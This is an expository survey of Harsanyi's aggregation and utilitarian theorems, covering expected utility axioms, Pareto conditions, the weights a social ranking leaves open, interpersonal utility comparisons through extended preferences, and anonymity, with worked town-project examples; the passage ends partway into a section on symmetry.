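# Interpersonal Comparisons and Anonymity in Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems, With and Without Continuity and Completeness

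## Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and the weights it leaves open

Classical utilitarianism holds that one state of affairs is better than another when it contains a greater sum of well-being. Its defenders long argued for the importance of well-being but said little about why it should be summed. John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare all took summing for granted, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025). In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for summing by proving that if the members of a society, and the society itself, all rank risky options as expected utility theory prescribes, and if the society respects unanimous preference among its members, then social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities.

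Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, calls this result the Aggregation Theorem and its conclusion a "weighted utilitarian" rule. Harsanyi's premises guarantee that weights exist but leave their sizes open, whereas classical utilitarianism counts everyone equally. Getting from weighted to unweighted sums requires comparisons of utility between people and anonymity, the condition that swapping which person has which welfare leaves social value unchanged. Later theorists have also asked how much of the result depends on premises that look more technical, such as the assumption that every pair of options has a ranking or that no option is infinitely better than another.

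### Lotteries, axioms and utility numbers

A town has enough money to build one of three projects, a library, a garden or a swimming pool. These projects are the social outcomes. A lottery is a probability distribution over social outcomes, such as a 40% chance of the library and a 60% chance of the pool. Building the garden for certain is also a lottery, with probability 1 on the garden. If p and r are lotteries, the mixture 0.3p + 0.7r is the lottery that runs p with probability 0.3 and r with probability 0.7.

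Each person in the town ranks the lotteries. Harsanyi read this ranking as the person's preferences, and the philosopher John Broome later proposed reading it as a ranking of what is better for that person. The mathematics is the same either way. Society also has a ranking. In Harsanyi's approach, as d'Aspremont and Mongin explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2008), it belongs to a "moral observer", any individual who forms preferences from a moral point of view, distinct from his or her personal ones.

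The least one can ask of such a ranking is that it be a preorder. A preorder is reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r), but it may leave some pairs unranked. Expected utility theory adds three axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries p and q, either p is at least as good as q, or q is at least as good as p, or both.
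- Continuity: no lottery is infinitely better than another. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then p mixed with a small enough chance of r is still better than q, and r mixed with a small enough chance of p is still worse than q.
- Strong independence: p is at least as good as q exactly when any mixture of p with a third lottery r is at least as good as the same mixture of q with r. (The mixture must give p and q some positive probability.)

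In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking with these properties can be represented by a function that assigns a number to each outcome. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when the expected value of that number, the average weighted by probability, is at least as high. Such a function is a von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility.

A person's utilities come from their own attitudes to risk. Suppose Ann likes the library best and the pool least. By completeness and continuity, there is some gamble between library and pool that she finds exactly as good as the garden for certain. Suppose it gives a 75% chance of the library and a 25% chance of the pool. If the library has utility 1 and the pool 0, the garden has utility 0.75. Now compare a fifty-fifty lottery over garden and pool with a lottery that gives a 40% chance of the library and a 60% chance of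 the pool. By strong independence, Ann finds the fifty-fifty lottery exactly as good after the garden is replaced with its equivalent gamble, which makes it a 37.5% chance of the library and otherwise the pool. Since 40% is more than 37.5%, she must prefer the other lottery. Expected utility gives the same ranking, 0.4 against 0.375, because computing it is the same substitution done in arithmetic.

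The choice of 1 and 0 as endpoints was a convention. If the library is instead assigned 28 and the pool 20, the garden moves to 26, the two lotteries come out at 23.2 and 23, and Ann's ranking is unchanged. Multiplying a VNM utility by any positive number and adding any constant leaves the preferences it represents the same, much like switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The ratios between differences also stay the same, so on every permissible scale the garden lies three quarters of the way up from the pool to the library. The zero and the unit, however, depend on the scale chosen. If somebody reports that the library is worth 8 to Ann, the 8 reflects the choice of scale as much as anything about Ann.

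Other transformations preserve less. If Ann's utilities are all positive, their squares still represent her ranking of the lotteries, but the square for a lottery is no longer the average of the squares for its outcomes. The squares are therefore not VNM utilities, and the theorem below holds only for VNM utilities.

### Respect for unanimity

The link between individual and social rankings is a principle of unanimity, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Harsanyi's 1955 version was the mildest: if everybody is indifferent between p and q, society is indifferent too. With that premise the aggregation theorem is the following. Let n individuals and society all satisfy the expected utility axioms, choose any VNM utilities u₁, …, uₙ for the individuals and U for society, and assume Pareto indifference. Then there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

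U(p) = a₁u₁(p) + a₂u₂(p) + … + aₙuₙ(p) + b.

The constant b does not affect comparisons. The numbers aᵢ are the weights, and under Pareto indifference alone they may be positive, zero or negative. For example, a one-person society that ranks all lotteries in the reverse of its member's order satisfies Pareto indifference. Stronger unanimity conditions rule this out.

| Condition | Content | Weights |
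|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | If everyone is indifferent between p and q, so is society | Any real numbers |
| Semi-strong Pareto | If everyone finds p at least as good as q, so does society | Zero or positive |
| Strong Pareto | Semi-strong Pareto, and if in addition someone finds p better, society finds p better | Strictly positive |

De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, proved that each condition holds if and only if social utility can be represented with weights of the corresponding kind. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, presents the same classification as a single theorem, which the economist John Weymark condensed from several. Harsanyi suggested a strengthened condition in a footnote in 1955 but adopted strong Pareto as his official premise only in 1992.

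The choice of unanimity principle matters, as two small examples from De Meyer and Mongin show. In the first, one of two people is indifferent between all options, so there is never a case where everybody strictly gains. A principle that covers only such cases then rules nothing out, and society can reverse the other person's ranking while still satisfying that principle and Pareto indifference. In the second, two people have exactly opposed interests. Whenever one gains the other loses, so the rule "if nobody loses and somebody gains, the change is an improvement" never applies. Society may then rank options by some feature that neither person cares about, in which case social utility is not a weighted sum of individual utilities. Strong Pareto avoids both problems because it combines this rule with Pareto indifference.

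### Why the sum comes out

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk isolate the step that produces addition, and it needs only two people and a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob each care only about whether they themselves get a holiday. Under one lottery both go if the coin lands heads and neither goes if it lands tails. Under another, Ann alone goes on heads and Bob alone on tails. Each person has a one-half chance of a holiday either way, so each is indifferent, and by Pareto indifference society is indifferent as well. Since social utility is an expected value,

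½U(both) + ½U(neither) = ½U(only Ann) + ½U(only Bob).

We can set U(neither) to zero, and then U(both) = U(only Ann) + U(only Bob). The value of the two holidays together is the sum of their separate values.

Critics of the theorem often object here. One lottery guarantees that the two people end up equal and the other guarantees that they end up unequal, so someone who cares about equality will not want society to be indifferent between them. But a critic cannot prefer the lottery that guarantees equality while keeping both the expected utility axioms for society and Pareto indifference for lotteries. Some critics therefore apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes, while others deny that the social ranking satisfies strong independence.

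The general proof has the same two ingredients. *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (Coulhon and Mongin, 1989) gives a short version. For each lottery p, let u(p) = (u₁(p), …, uₙ(p)) be the list of everyone's utilities. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference they have the same social utility. Social utility therefore depends only on the list, which means that U(p) = F(u(p)) for some function F. So far, F could have any shape.

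Expected utility removes the freedom of shape. Take two lotteries p and q with lists x and y, and mix them in proportions λ and 1 − λ. Because individual utilities are VNM, the mixture has the list λx + (1 − λ)y. Because social utility is VNM too, the mixture has social utility λU(p) + (1 − λ)U(q). Hence

F(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(y).

The lists that lotteries can produce form a convex set, one that contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and F changes at a constant rate along every such segment. F is therefore affine. It equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of each coordinate, and these multiples are the weights. Coulhon and Mongin prove this by shifting the set so that a point in its interior sits at the origin, showing that the shifted function is linear on the shifted set, and extending it to the whole n-dimensional space.

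This argument starts from real-valued utilities, which completeness and continuity make it possible to assign to each ranking. Versions without continuity use vector-valued utilities. Harsanyi's own proof was less direct and had gaps. Michael Resnik noticed in 1983 that it relied on an unstated assumption, roughly that any outcome for one person can be combined with any outcome for the others, and Coulhon and Mongin found a technical error in the 1977 restatement. Neither fault affects the theorem, which holds without the extra assumption.

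The theorem is also stable under small violations of unanimity. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) allows social utility to put p below q when everyone finds p at least as good as q, but by no more than some margin ε. Social utility then differs from a weighted sum of individual utilities by at most ε/2 at every lottery.

### When the weights are unique

The theorem does not by itself determine a unique set of weights. Suppose Ann and Carol have the same utilities, and social utility is the sum of the two. Then social utility also equals twice Ann's utility plus zero times Carol's, or three times Ann's minus Carol's. All three formulas agree on every lottery, so the social ranking does not determine whether Carol's weight is positive, zero or negative.

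The condition that excludes such cases is Independent Prospects: for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which that person is not indifferent and everybody else is. Its effect is easy to see. Let p and q be such a pair for person i, and subtract the formula for U(q) from the formula for U(p). Everyone else's terms cancel, and what remains is U(p) − U(q) = aᵢ(uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q)), so that

aᵢ = (U(p) − U(q)) / (uᵢ(p) − uᵢ(q)).

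Fixing the utility scales makes the right-hand side a definite number. Under strong Pareto, its numerator and denominator have the same sign, so the weight is positive. If only the individual scales are fixed, the weights are unique up to a common positive factor, so their ratios are still definite.

Coulhon and Mongin show that Independent Prospects holds exactly when no person's utility is a weighted sum of the others' utilities plus a constant. One half of their proof applies Harsanyi's theorem to an individual. If Independent Prospects fails for Carol, then she is indifferent whenever everyone else is. The theorem, with Carol in the place of society, then makes her utility a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. Coulhon and Mongin doubted that strong Pareto could guarantee positive weights when Independent Prospects fails. Six years later, De Meyer and Mongin showed that under strong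 Pareto, at least one of the many sets of weights that fit contains only positive weights.

With m outcomes to rank, the lists of utilities fill at most m − 1 dimensions, so at most m − 1 people can satisfy the condition together. Three building projects are enough for a society of two but far too few for a town of a thousand. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that ethical theory may consider merely possible situations, including ones where people's fortunes vary independently. That is fair if the aim is a general theory of the good, but a real social ranking of a few policies may not be enough for an economist to infer the weights.

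### Multiplying one person's utility by ten

Even unique weights are unique only relative to the scales chosen for the utilities. Suppose that in the town example Bob likes the pool best and the library least, Ann's utilities run from 0 to 8 and Bob's from 0 to 5, and the social ranking gives each a weight of 1. Independent Prospects holds because Ann but not Bob is indifferent between the garden and a 75% chance of the library with the pool otherwise, and Bob but not Ann is indifferent between the garden and a 60% chance of the pool with the library otherwise.

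| Project | Ann | Bob | Social utility, weights 1 and 1 | Bob's utility × 10 | Social utility, weights 1 and 0.1 | Social utility, weights 1 and 1, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Garden | 6 | 3 | 9 | 30 | 9 | 36 |
| Pool | 0 | 5 | 5 | 50 | 5 | 50 |

Society ranks the garden first, the library second and the pool last. If we multiply Bob's utilities by ten, the new values of 0, 30 and 50 represent the same ranking of lotteries as 0, 3 and 5. The social ranking also stays the same, but Bob's weight must fall from 1 to 0.1 to express it on the new scale. Keeping the weight at 1 would put the pool first.

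For any positive k, aᵢuᵢ = (aᵢ/k)(kuᵢ), so if a person's utility is multiplied by k, their weight must be divided by k to keep the sum the same. Nascimento notes that rescaling individual utilities leaves the class of weighted sums as a whole unchanged. Karni and Weymark observe in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024) that the ratio of two people's weights works like an exchange rate, converting utility differences for one into utility differences for the other. This ratio depends on the units in which each person's utility is measured.

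Suppose a social ranking gives Ann a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0.001. A thousandth of Bob's VNM utility represents his preferences as well as the original does, and if we use it instead, both weights become 1. Rescaling utilities in this way can turn any weighted sum with positive weights into an unweighted one without changing the social ranking, and it can also make equal weights wildly unequal. The weights alone therefore carry no information about equal treatment. Whether the town neglects Bob depends on how much the pool matters to Bob compared with how much the library matters to Ann, and their separate VNM utilities do not contain that comparison.

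*Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that applied welfare economics usually takes the planner's utility to be the plain average of individual VNM utilities. This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, but the theorem does not justify equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility already has a meaning. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from the theorem and add axioms because the theorem does not identify the weights.

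*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin 1994) takes up a related objection from the economist Amartya Sen. Harsanyi considers one fixed set of individual rankings and one social ranking. If Bob's tastes changed, nothing in the premises would tie the new weights to the old, and a rule whose weights shift with the utilities it adds up is hardly utilitarianism. Sen wanted the weights to be determined independently of the utility functions, and in particular to equal 1. His objection is sound against the 1955 result.

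### Agreed probabilities

Throughout, Ann, Bob and society accept the same probabilities. If they disagree, unanimity can rest on conflicting beliefs. Ann and Bob may both welcome a bet on tomorrow's rain because she is sure it will rain and he is sure it will not. According to Peitler and Schlag's summary, the economist Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that when beliefs as well as tastes differ, society's preferences cannot both satisfy the Pareto condition and have an expected utility representation with their own probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish applying the Pareto principle before the uncertainty resolves from applying it afterwards and adding a theory of rational decision for society. The two approaches are compatible when everyone agrees on the probabilities, but not when beliefs differ. Proposed solutions weaken either the Pareto condition or the rationality conditions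 on society.

### The aggregation theorem and the utilitarian theorem

Two results go by Harsanyi's name, and writers sometimes conflate them. The aggregation theorem uses the premises set out above, makes no interpersonal comparisons of welfare, and yields a weighted sum. The utilitarian theorem adds an impartiality premise. The version in *utilitarianism with and without expected utility* assumes the expected utility axioms for individual and social rankings, strong Pareto, and indifference to permutations of individuals, and it yields an unweighted sum of utilities measured on a common scale. The aggregation theorem would hold even for a society whose members' welfare could not be compared, but the impartiality premise would have no content there, because swapping Ann's welfare with Bob's presupposes that Bob could be exactly as well off as Ann is now.

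## Comparing utilities between people

Claims that compare the welfare of different people come in two kinds. Level comparisons concern who is better off. For example, a university lecturer today is better off than the average slave was in ancient Rome. Unit comparisons concern who gains or loses more. When Donald gives $5 towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region, he loses much less than the child can expect to gain. Both examples follow *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016), which takes it as given that some claims of each kind are true. The two kinds are independent. A doctor may know that a drug will do Ann twice as much good as Bob without knowing which of them is worse off, and may know who is worse off without knowing whom the drug would help more.

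### Rescalings that leave comparisons unchanged

Utility numbers are informative only in the respects that are the same on every permissible scale. So far, the town could multiply and shift Ann's and Bob's utilities separately, which meant no comparison between the two held on every scale. Comparisons between people become meaningful when fewer rescalings are permissible.

| What is comparable | Permissible rescalings | What survives |
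|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | Multiply each person's utility by a positive number of its own and add a constant of its own | Comparisons within one person's life |
| Units | Multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number and add a different constant for each person | Who gains more |
| Levels | Apply the same increasing function to everyone's utility | Who is better off |
| Levels and units | Multiply everyone's utility by the same positive number and add the same constant | Both |

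Mongin turns such permissions to rescale utilities into conditions on social rules. A rule that takes everybody's utility functions as input must return the same social ranking after any permissible rescaling. A sum over a fixed population passes this test when only units are comparable. To see why, suppose that Ann's and Bob's original utilities in the town example are on a common scale. The table compares them with two altered versions, one that adds 100 to all of Bob's utilities and one that squares everybody's.

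| Project | Ann, Bob | Sum | Ann, Bob + 100 | Sum | Both squared | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 8, 0 | 8 | 8, 100 | 108 | 64, 0 | 64 |
| Garden | 6, 3 | 9 | 6, 103 | 109 | 36, 9 | 45 |
| Pool | 0, 5 | 5 | 0, 105 | 105 | 0, 25 | 25 |

Adding 100 to Bob's utilities puts his utility above Ann's in the garden, where it used to be lower. The garden still has the highest sum, followed by the library and then the pool, because the extra 100 is added to every sum. Moving from the library to the garden still lowers Ann's utility by 2 and raises Bob's by 3. If we instead square both people's utilities, whoever was better off is still better off, but the library now has the highest sum, because Ann's loss from the move grows from 2 to 28 while Bob's gain grows only from 3 to 9.

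A rule that judges each project by its worst-off person requires comparisons of people's utility levels, but not of their gains and losses. It picks the garden both on the original scale and after squaring. After the addition to Bob's utilities, Ann is the worst-off person under every project, so the rule picks the library.

The cancellation depends on the same people existing in every option. If one option contained Ann alone and another contained Ann and Bob, the extra 100 would be added to only one total, and the ranking could reverse. Comparing sums across different populations therefore requires a meaningful zero as well as a common unit.

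If even units are not comparable, hardly any rule is left. In 1970 Sen considered rules that work for every possible set of utility functions, rank one option above another whenever everybody prefers it, and rank two options based only on how people fare in those two. He proved that if rescaling each person's utility separately never changes the ranking, such a rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail. Mongin proves the same for VNM utilities, with strong Pareto in place of Sen's weaker condition. Mongin's other conditions imply that society prefers one option to another whenever some fixed weighted sum of utilities is higher. Suppose Ann and Bob both have positive weights, and Bob's gain from some change outweighs Ann's loss. Multiplying Ann's utilities by a large enough number makes her loss outweigh his gain, but rescaling must not change the ranking.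 The contradiction disappears only if one person has all the weight. The result does not apply to the 1955 theorem, which deals with a single set of rankings, so the weights can change along with the scales.

### One ranking of prospects for everyone

Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem assumes that both levels and units of utility are comparable between people. Each person i has a VNM utility uᵢ, and lottery p is at least as good for i as lottery q is for j exactly when the expected value of uᵢ under p is at least the expected value of uⱼ under q. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* derives a simpler tool, the individual preorder, from this assumption.

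A welfare state contains everything that bears on how well off a person is, so two people in the same welfare state are equally well off. It could be a single number, a list of components such as pleasure, achievement and resources, or a pairing of objective circumstances with tastes. Every lottery over social outcomes gives each person a prospect, which is a probability distribution over welfare states. The individual preorder is a single ranking of prospects used for all comparisons within and between lives. A person who faces prospect P is at least as well off as a person who faces prospect Q if and only if the preorder ranks P at least as high as Q. The value of a prospect therefore does not depend on who faces it. Like any preorder, the ranking may leave some pairs of prospects unranked.

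Harsanyi's assumption yields this ranking if we take a person's welfare state in an outcome to be their utility level there. On the common scale above, a coin toss between library and pool gives Ann an even chance of 8 or 0, and Bob an even chance of 0 or 5. Harsanyi ranks prospects by expected level, so Ann's prospect (4) is better than Bob's (2.5), and it would still be better if Bob faced it and Ann faced the other. One ranking of prospects therefore contains all his comparisons, both for a single person and between people.

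Using utility levels as welfare states presupposes expected utility theory, which many later results are meant to avoid. A more neutral construction, which doesn't use probabilities, starts with pairs of an outcome and a person, such as (library, Bob). Two pairs are the same welfare state when the first outcome is exactly as good for the first person as the second outcome is for the second person. In the town, (library, Bob) and (pool, Ann) are the same state, so the six pairs make five welfare states.

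If the individual preorder does satisfy expected utility theory, then level comparisons also determine unit comparisons. Suppose Bob's utilities are given on an unrelated scale, as 0, 30 and 50. If we judge that Bob with the library is exactly as well off as Ann with the pool, their zeros coincide. If we also judge that Bob with the pool is exactly as well off as Ann with a 62.5% chance of the library and otherwise the pool, his 50 equals her 5. His utilities must therefore be divided by ten, and after that we can only rescale both people's utilities together.

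### Four reasons to accept a single ranking

If welfare depends on preferences, a single ranking looks implausible, because people want different things. Differences in taste are compatible with a single ranking if tastes are part of the welfare state, because a pool for a keen swimmer and a pool for someone who hates water are then different states. Differences in attitudes to risk are harder to accommodate, since the ranking covers gambles over welfare states and Ann may be more cautious than Bob about those gambles. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* lists four views on which a single ranking is still reasonable, without choosing among them.

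One view appeals to idealised preferences, the ones people would share if they were fully informed and fully rational, even though their actual preferences differ. Another treats welfare comparisons as objective evaluative facts, which may still depend partly on how far people get what they want. This view fits easily with hedonism, since a hedonist can compare pleasures, and with the theory that a good life consists of items on an objective list. It is harder to combine with theories that ground welfare in each person's preferences.

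The ranking may instead express the preferences or judgements of one impartial person, the social planner. This view is the easiest to satisfy because it requires only a planner with consistent judgements, but different planners may produce different social rankings, and the view gives no way to tell which is right. Finally, the ranking may represent a social consensus, which need not be unanimous and which society might form by pooling individual preferences. Pooling needs its own rule, so society would have to solve part of the aggregation problem before applying the aggregation theorem.

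### Extended preferences

Harsanyi defended interpersonal comparisons by appealing to idealised preferences. Ann's preferences order outcomes for Ann and Bob's order them for Bob. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Adler (2014) observes that such preferences give no apparent basis for comparing one person with another. Harsanyi therefore introduced extended preferences, which rank extended alternatives. An extended alternative combines an objective situation with the tastes and attitudes of the person in it. If Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish, Makena can ask herself whether she would rather eat meat as herself, with her own tastes, or eat fish as Laurence, with Laurence's tastes. One person's ranking of extended alternatives is enough to compare utility levels between people. If the ranking also covers lotteries and obeys the expected utility axioms, it yields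 a utility function on a common scale.

It is not obvious that such preferences make sense. Makena is not Laurence and could not have been, so a preference for a world in which she is identical to him seems to be about something impossible. Adler suggests that ranking different people's lives is a judgement about which life is better. This is coherent, but Greaves and Lederman point out that it gives up the aim of deriving comparisons from preferences. Their own answer uses a distinction from the theory of belief. A madman named Heimson may believe that he himself is David Hume while knowing that Heimson is not Hume. A pair consisting of a world and a person in it can represent this belief about his own place in the world. Makena's extended preferences rank such pairs. She can have them while knowing that she will never be Laurence, just as a sick person can prefer to be well without expecting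 it. This answer seems right, but different people may have different extended preferences, and then there is no single ranking to use as the individual preorder.

Harsanyi argued in 1977 that rational people have the same preferences over extended alternatives. He reasoned that people's tastes differ because of their genes and histories, and that psychological laws connect these causes with the tastes. He thought that if the description of an extended alternative includes these causes, nothing remains that could make two people rank the alternatives differently.

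Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows where this goes wrong. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort c and excitement e depend on age t, and that the formula

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

represents them. Multiplying by 100/t gives another formula,

V = log c + (100/t − 1) log e,

which represents the same preferences at every age. Take c = 100 and e = 10, with logarithms to base ten. Between the ages of 25 and 50, U rises from 1.25 to 1.5 and V falls from 5 to 3. If the rise in U showed that the person likes getting older, the fall in V would show the reverse. In fact neither shows anything about a preference over ages, because age is a cause of the preferences here and the formulas rank only comfort and excitement.

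Harsanyi's universal function has the same structure. It gives everyone's preferences once their causes are specified, but it contains a separate ranking for each set of causes. Broome, an academic, prefers an academic's life with an academic's values to a financial adviser's life with an adviser's values, because he cares about adding to knowledge. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Each can consider the full causal history of either life, but does so with the values their own history has given them.

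Broome finds a different argument interwoven with this one. If Broome took on every characteristic of another person, nothing of his own personality would remain, so that life would be exactly as good for him as it is for the other person. The same holds for anyone else who imagines living that life. If people prefer what is better for them, everyone must therefore rank such lives the same way. Broome accepts this argument up to the claim that people prefer what is better for them. That claim might mean that a life is better because someone prefers it, but then whether one stranger is better off than another would depend on Broome's tastes, which is absurd. It might mean only that rational and well-informed people prefer what is better. In that case, people who value knowledge and people who value opulence could still rank lives differently without being irrational, since Broome doubts that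 any objective scale ranks every pair of lives. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* cites Broome and a 2001 critique by Mongin as reasons not to rely on Harsanyi's argument.

The argument could still succeed for a narrower kind of agreement. Harsanyi's principle of acceptance requires only that everybody, when imagining Olga's possible lives, rank them as Olga does. Greaves and Lederman show why a theory that bases welfare on preferences needs something like it. Suppose Olga and Neil each prefer their own life in world w to their own life in world z, but everybody would rather be Olga in z than Neil in w, and would rather be Neil in z than Olga in w. If welfare follows each person's preferences about their own life, and also follows unanimous preferences between different people's lives, then Olga in w is better off than Olga in z, who is better off than Neil in w, who is better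 off than Neil in z, who is better off than Olga in w. The principle of acceptance rules out preferences that generate this circle.

Harsanyi defended the principle as a form of consumers' sovereignty. But Quinn can respect Petra's right to choose her own dinner and still prefer that he eat fish if he were Petra, with her taste for meat. Likewise, Olga, who values scholarship, may think so little of a banker's desires that she would want them frustrated if they were hers. Neither preference violates ordinary standards of information and rationality.

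Greaves and Lederman then consider stricter standards. If rational people must rank one life at least as high as another whenever it is at least as good, the principle of acceptance follows. But so does a great deal of incomparability, because two lives can be comparable only if no two rational people have opposite strict preferences between them. One rational person among millions who thinks education makes a life worse would prevent a life with more education from being better than an otherwise identical life with less. If rational preferences must instead match the facts about welfare exactly, everybody agrees, but only because the theory defines rational preferences and welfare in terms of each other. What Robert would rationally prefer could also depend on whether Sarah exists, because his preferences have to match hers.

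These objections badly damage the idealised-preference defence, but the individual preorder itself remains usable. Because it may be incomplete, a theorist can accept widespread incomparability, though the social ranking will then leave most conflicts between people unresolved. Pooling extended preferences that differ is also difficult, since Greaves and Lederman found in a companion paper that it raises problems like those in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. For those who still want to derive comparisons from preferences, they recommend either using the structure of each person's own ranking, as the 0-to-1 scale does, or treating strength of desire as a basic fact that is comparable between people. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, concludes from the failure of the extended-preference approach that ordinalism, the view that information about well-being can come only from preferences,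 is false.

### Comparisons as a result of the theorem

The theorem itself may supply the comparisons. Harsanyi maintained that the aggregation theorem does not depend on them, but many readers have suspected that its premises tacitly contain them. Broome locates them in completeness. A town that ranks every pair of options must rank pairs in which Ann gains and Bob loses, which requires weighing her gain against his loss. Mongin agrees that the premises contain comparisons but doubts that completeness is the only source. A town that ranked only some of these conflicts would still be making comparisons in those cases, and so would any town whose social utility depends on the list of individual utilities. On either account the theorem is not circular, because the premises assume only that gains and losses can somehow be weighed, and the theorem proves that the weighing takes the form of a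 sum.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome goes further and uses the conclusion to define the comparisons. On his view, judging that a benefit to Bob counts for more than a benefit to Ann is also judging that it is the greater benefit. The quantity of a person's good gets its meaning from how it adds up to the general good. In the town, society prefers the garden, which is better for Bob and worse for Ann than the library. For Broome, this already means that Bob's gain is larger than Ann's loss. The units that make all the weights equal to 1 are then correct by definition, so equal weights need no separate argument.

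Broome reads the social ranking as a ranking of what is really better, so a town that ignores Bob can still be mistaken. But under the definition, nobody can coherently claim that a benefit to Bob is as large as a benefit to Ann but counts for less. Many people would think they understand this claim, and that it describes a common kind of injustice.

Nebel (2022), in *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being*, argues that Harsanyi was right and that even the weighted sum needs no interpersonal comparisons, provided the weights are dimensional constants instead of pure numbers. Nebel rejects both the view that the premises contain such comparisons and the view that the theorem produces them. On a shopping bill, the price of apples per kilogram and the price of milk per litre convert both quantities into euros, which can be added. If a kilogram of apples costs as much as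 three litres of milk, it does not follow that the apples and the milk are the same quantity, or that there is any common quantity of which they have equal amounts. In the same way, Ann's and Bob's weights convert their individual goods into social good. Changing Bob's scale changes the number that expresses his weight but not the weight itself, just as quoting the price of milk per pint changes the number but not the price.

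If this is right, the social ranking establishes only that two benefits contribute equally to social good, and Broome's further claim that they are therefore equal benefits goes beyond the theorem. Nebel's reading also explains why the aggregation theorem could hold in a society whose members' welfare was incomparable. But on this reading we cannot ask whether the weights are equal until interpersonal comparisons come from somewhere else, because constants with different dimensions are neither equal nor unequal.

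### Comparisons from departures from expected utility

Mononen, in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, proves that the ranking can reveal more when society does not obey expected utility theory. Individuals still do. Society, however, has a whole set of possible weights, each adding up to 1, and evaluates every option with the weights from the set that give it the lowest value:

W(p) = min over λ in Λ of [λ₁u₁(p) + … + λₙuₙ(p)].

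If the set Λ contains a single list of weights, W(p) is a weighted sum of utilities. If it contains every possible list, W(p) is the utility of the worst-off person. An intermediate set can make W(p) the average of the lowest utility and the mean utility. With two people, this rule gives a weight of ¾ to whoever is worse off and ¼ to the other.

The switch in weights makes it possible to compare Ann's and Bob's utilities. Society gives the utility of whoever is worse off three times the weight of the other's. The social ranking shows where the weights switch, and at that point Ann and Bob are equally well off. If someone multiplies Bob's utilities by ten and adjusts the weights to compensate, one list of weights adds up to 0.775 and the other to 0.325, so the formula no longer has the required form. A weighted sum uses the same weights everywhere, so it has no switch to identify where the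 two are equally well off.

Mononen's theorem has two conditions. First, the set of utility lists that lotteries can produce must have an interior, which Independent Prospects guarantees. Second, every redistribution that makes one person better off and another worse off must change social value in at least one situation, or equivalently, Λ must have an interior. Under these conditions, the weights are unique and the utilities are unique up to a common rescaling and a common shift, so both levels and units are comparable. The theorem concerns the smallest set of weights that represents the ranking. In a town where Ann is always worse off than Bob, the rate at which their utilities trade off never changes, so this set contains a single list of weights and the comparison is lost.

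For a mixture of the lowest and the mean utility, identification fails only when the lowest has no influence. Mononen therefore calls utilitarianism a knife-edge case. However, the method cannot help interpret Harsanyi's weights, because it requires society to give up strong independence, which Harsanyi's theorem assumes. Society follows expected utility only when there are no trade-offs between people, and otherwise it may prefer to toss a coin between two unequal outcomes. Mononen leaves open whether the method extends to other social rules or to individuals who depart from expected utility.

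The formula also assumes that the switch comes where people are equally well off. Suppose a town gave Bob priority until his utility was twice Ann's. Mononen's method would treat them as equally well off at that point, because the rate changes there. Like Broome's definition, the method recovers the comparisons that fit a social ranking, so a biased ranking yields biased comparisons.

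## How anonymity makes the weights equal

When Ann's and Bob's utilities are on a common scale, anonymity turns a weighted sum of them into an unweighted one. The aggregation theorem implies that social utility is a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + b. Anonymity implies that a situation with Ann at 1 and Bob at 0 is exactly as good as one with Ann at 0 and Bob at 1, so a₁ + b = a₂ + b, and the weights are equal. In a larger society, the same comparison between Ann and each other person shows that all the weights are equal.

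Harsanyi reached equal weights in two ways. In his 1977 book he required social welfare to be a symmetric function of individual utilities, which leads to the algebra above. In 1955, after proving the aggregation theorem, he had argued instead that someone judging from an impersonal standpoint should choose as if they had an equal chance of taking the place of anyone in society. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* (Ben_West, 2020) quotes the 1955 paper's description of the expected utility of that gamble as "the arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals in the society". Harsanyi thought that this step needed no further ethical postulate. For a fixed population the mean is the sum divided by a constant, so the two rank options the same way. The rankings can differ when options differ in how many people exist, and in those cases Harsanyi preferred the mean.

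Both arguments assume a common scale. The mean of Ann's 6 and Bob's 3 is meaningless if we could just as well write Bob's 3 as 30.

### Symmetry with one profile and no common scale

A profile consists of one utility function for each person. The 1955 theorem takes a single profile as given, and Mongin rejects two common ways of deriving equal weights from it.

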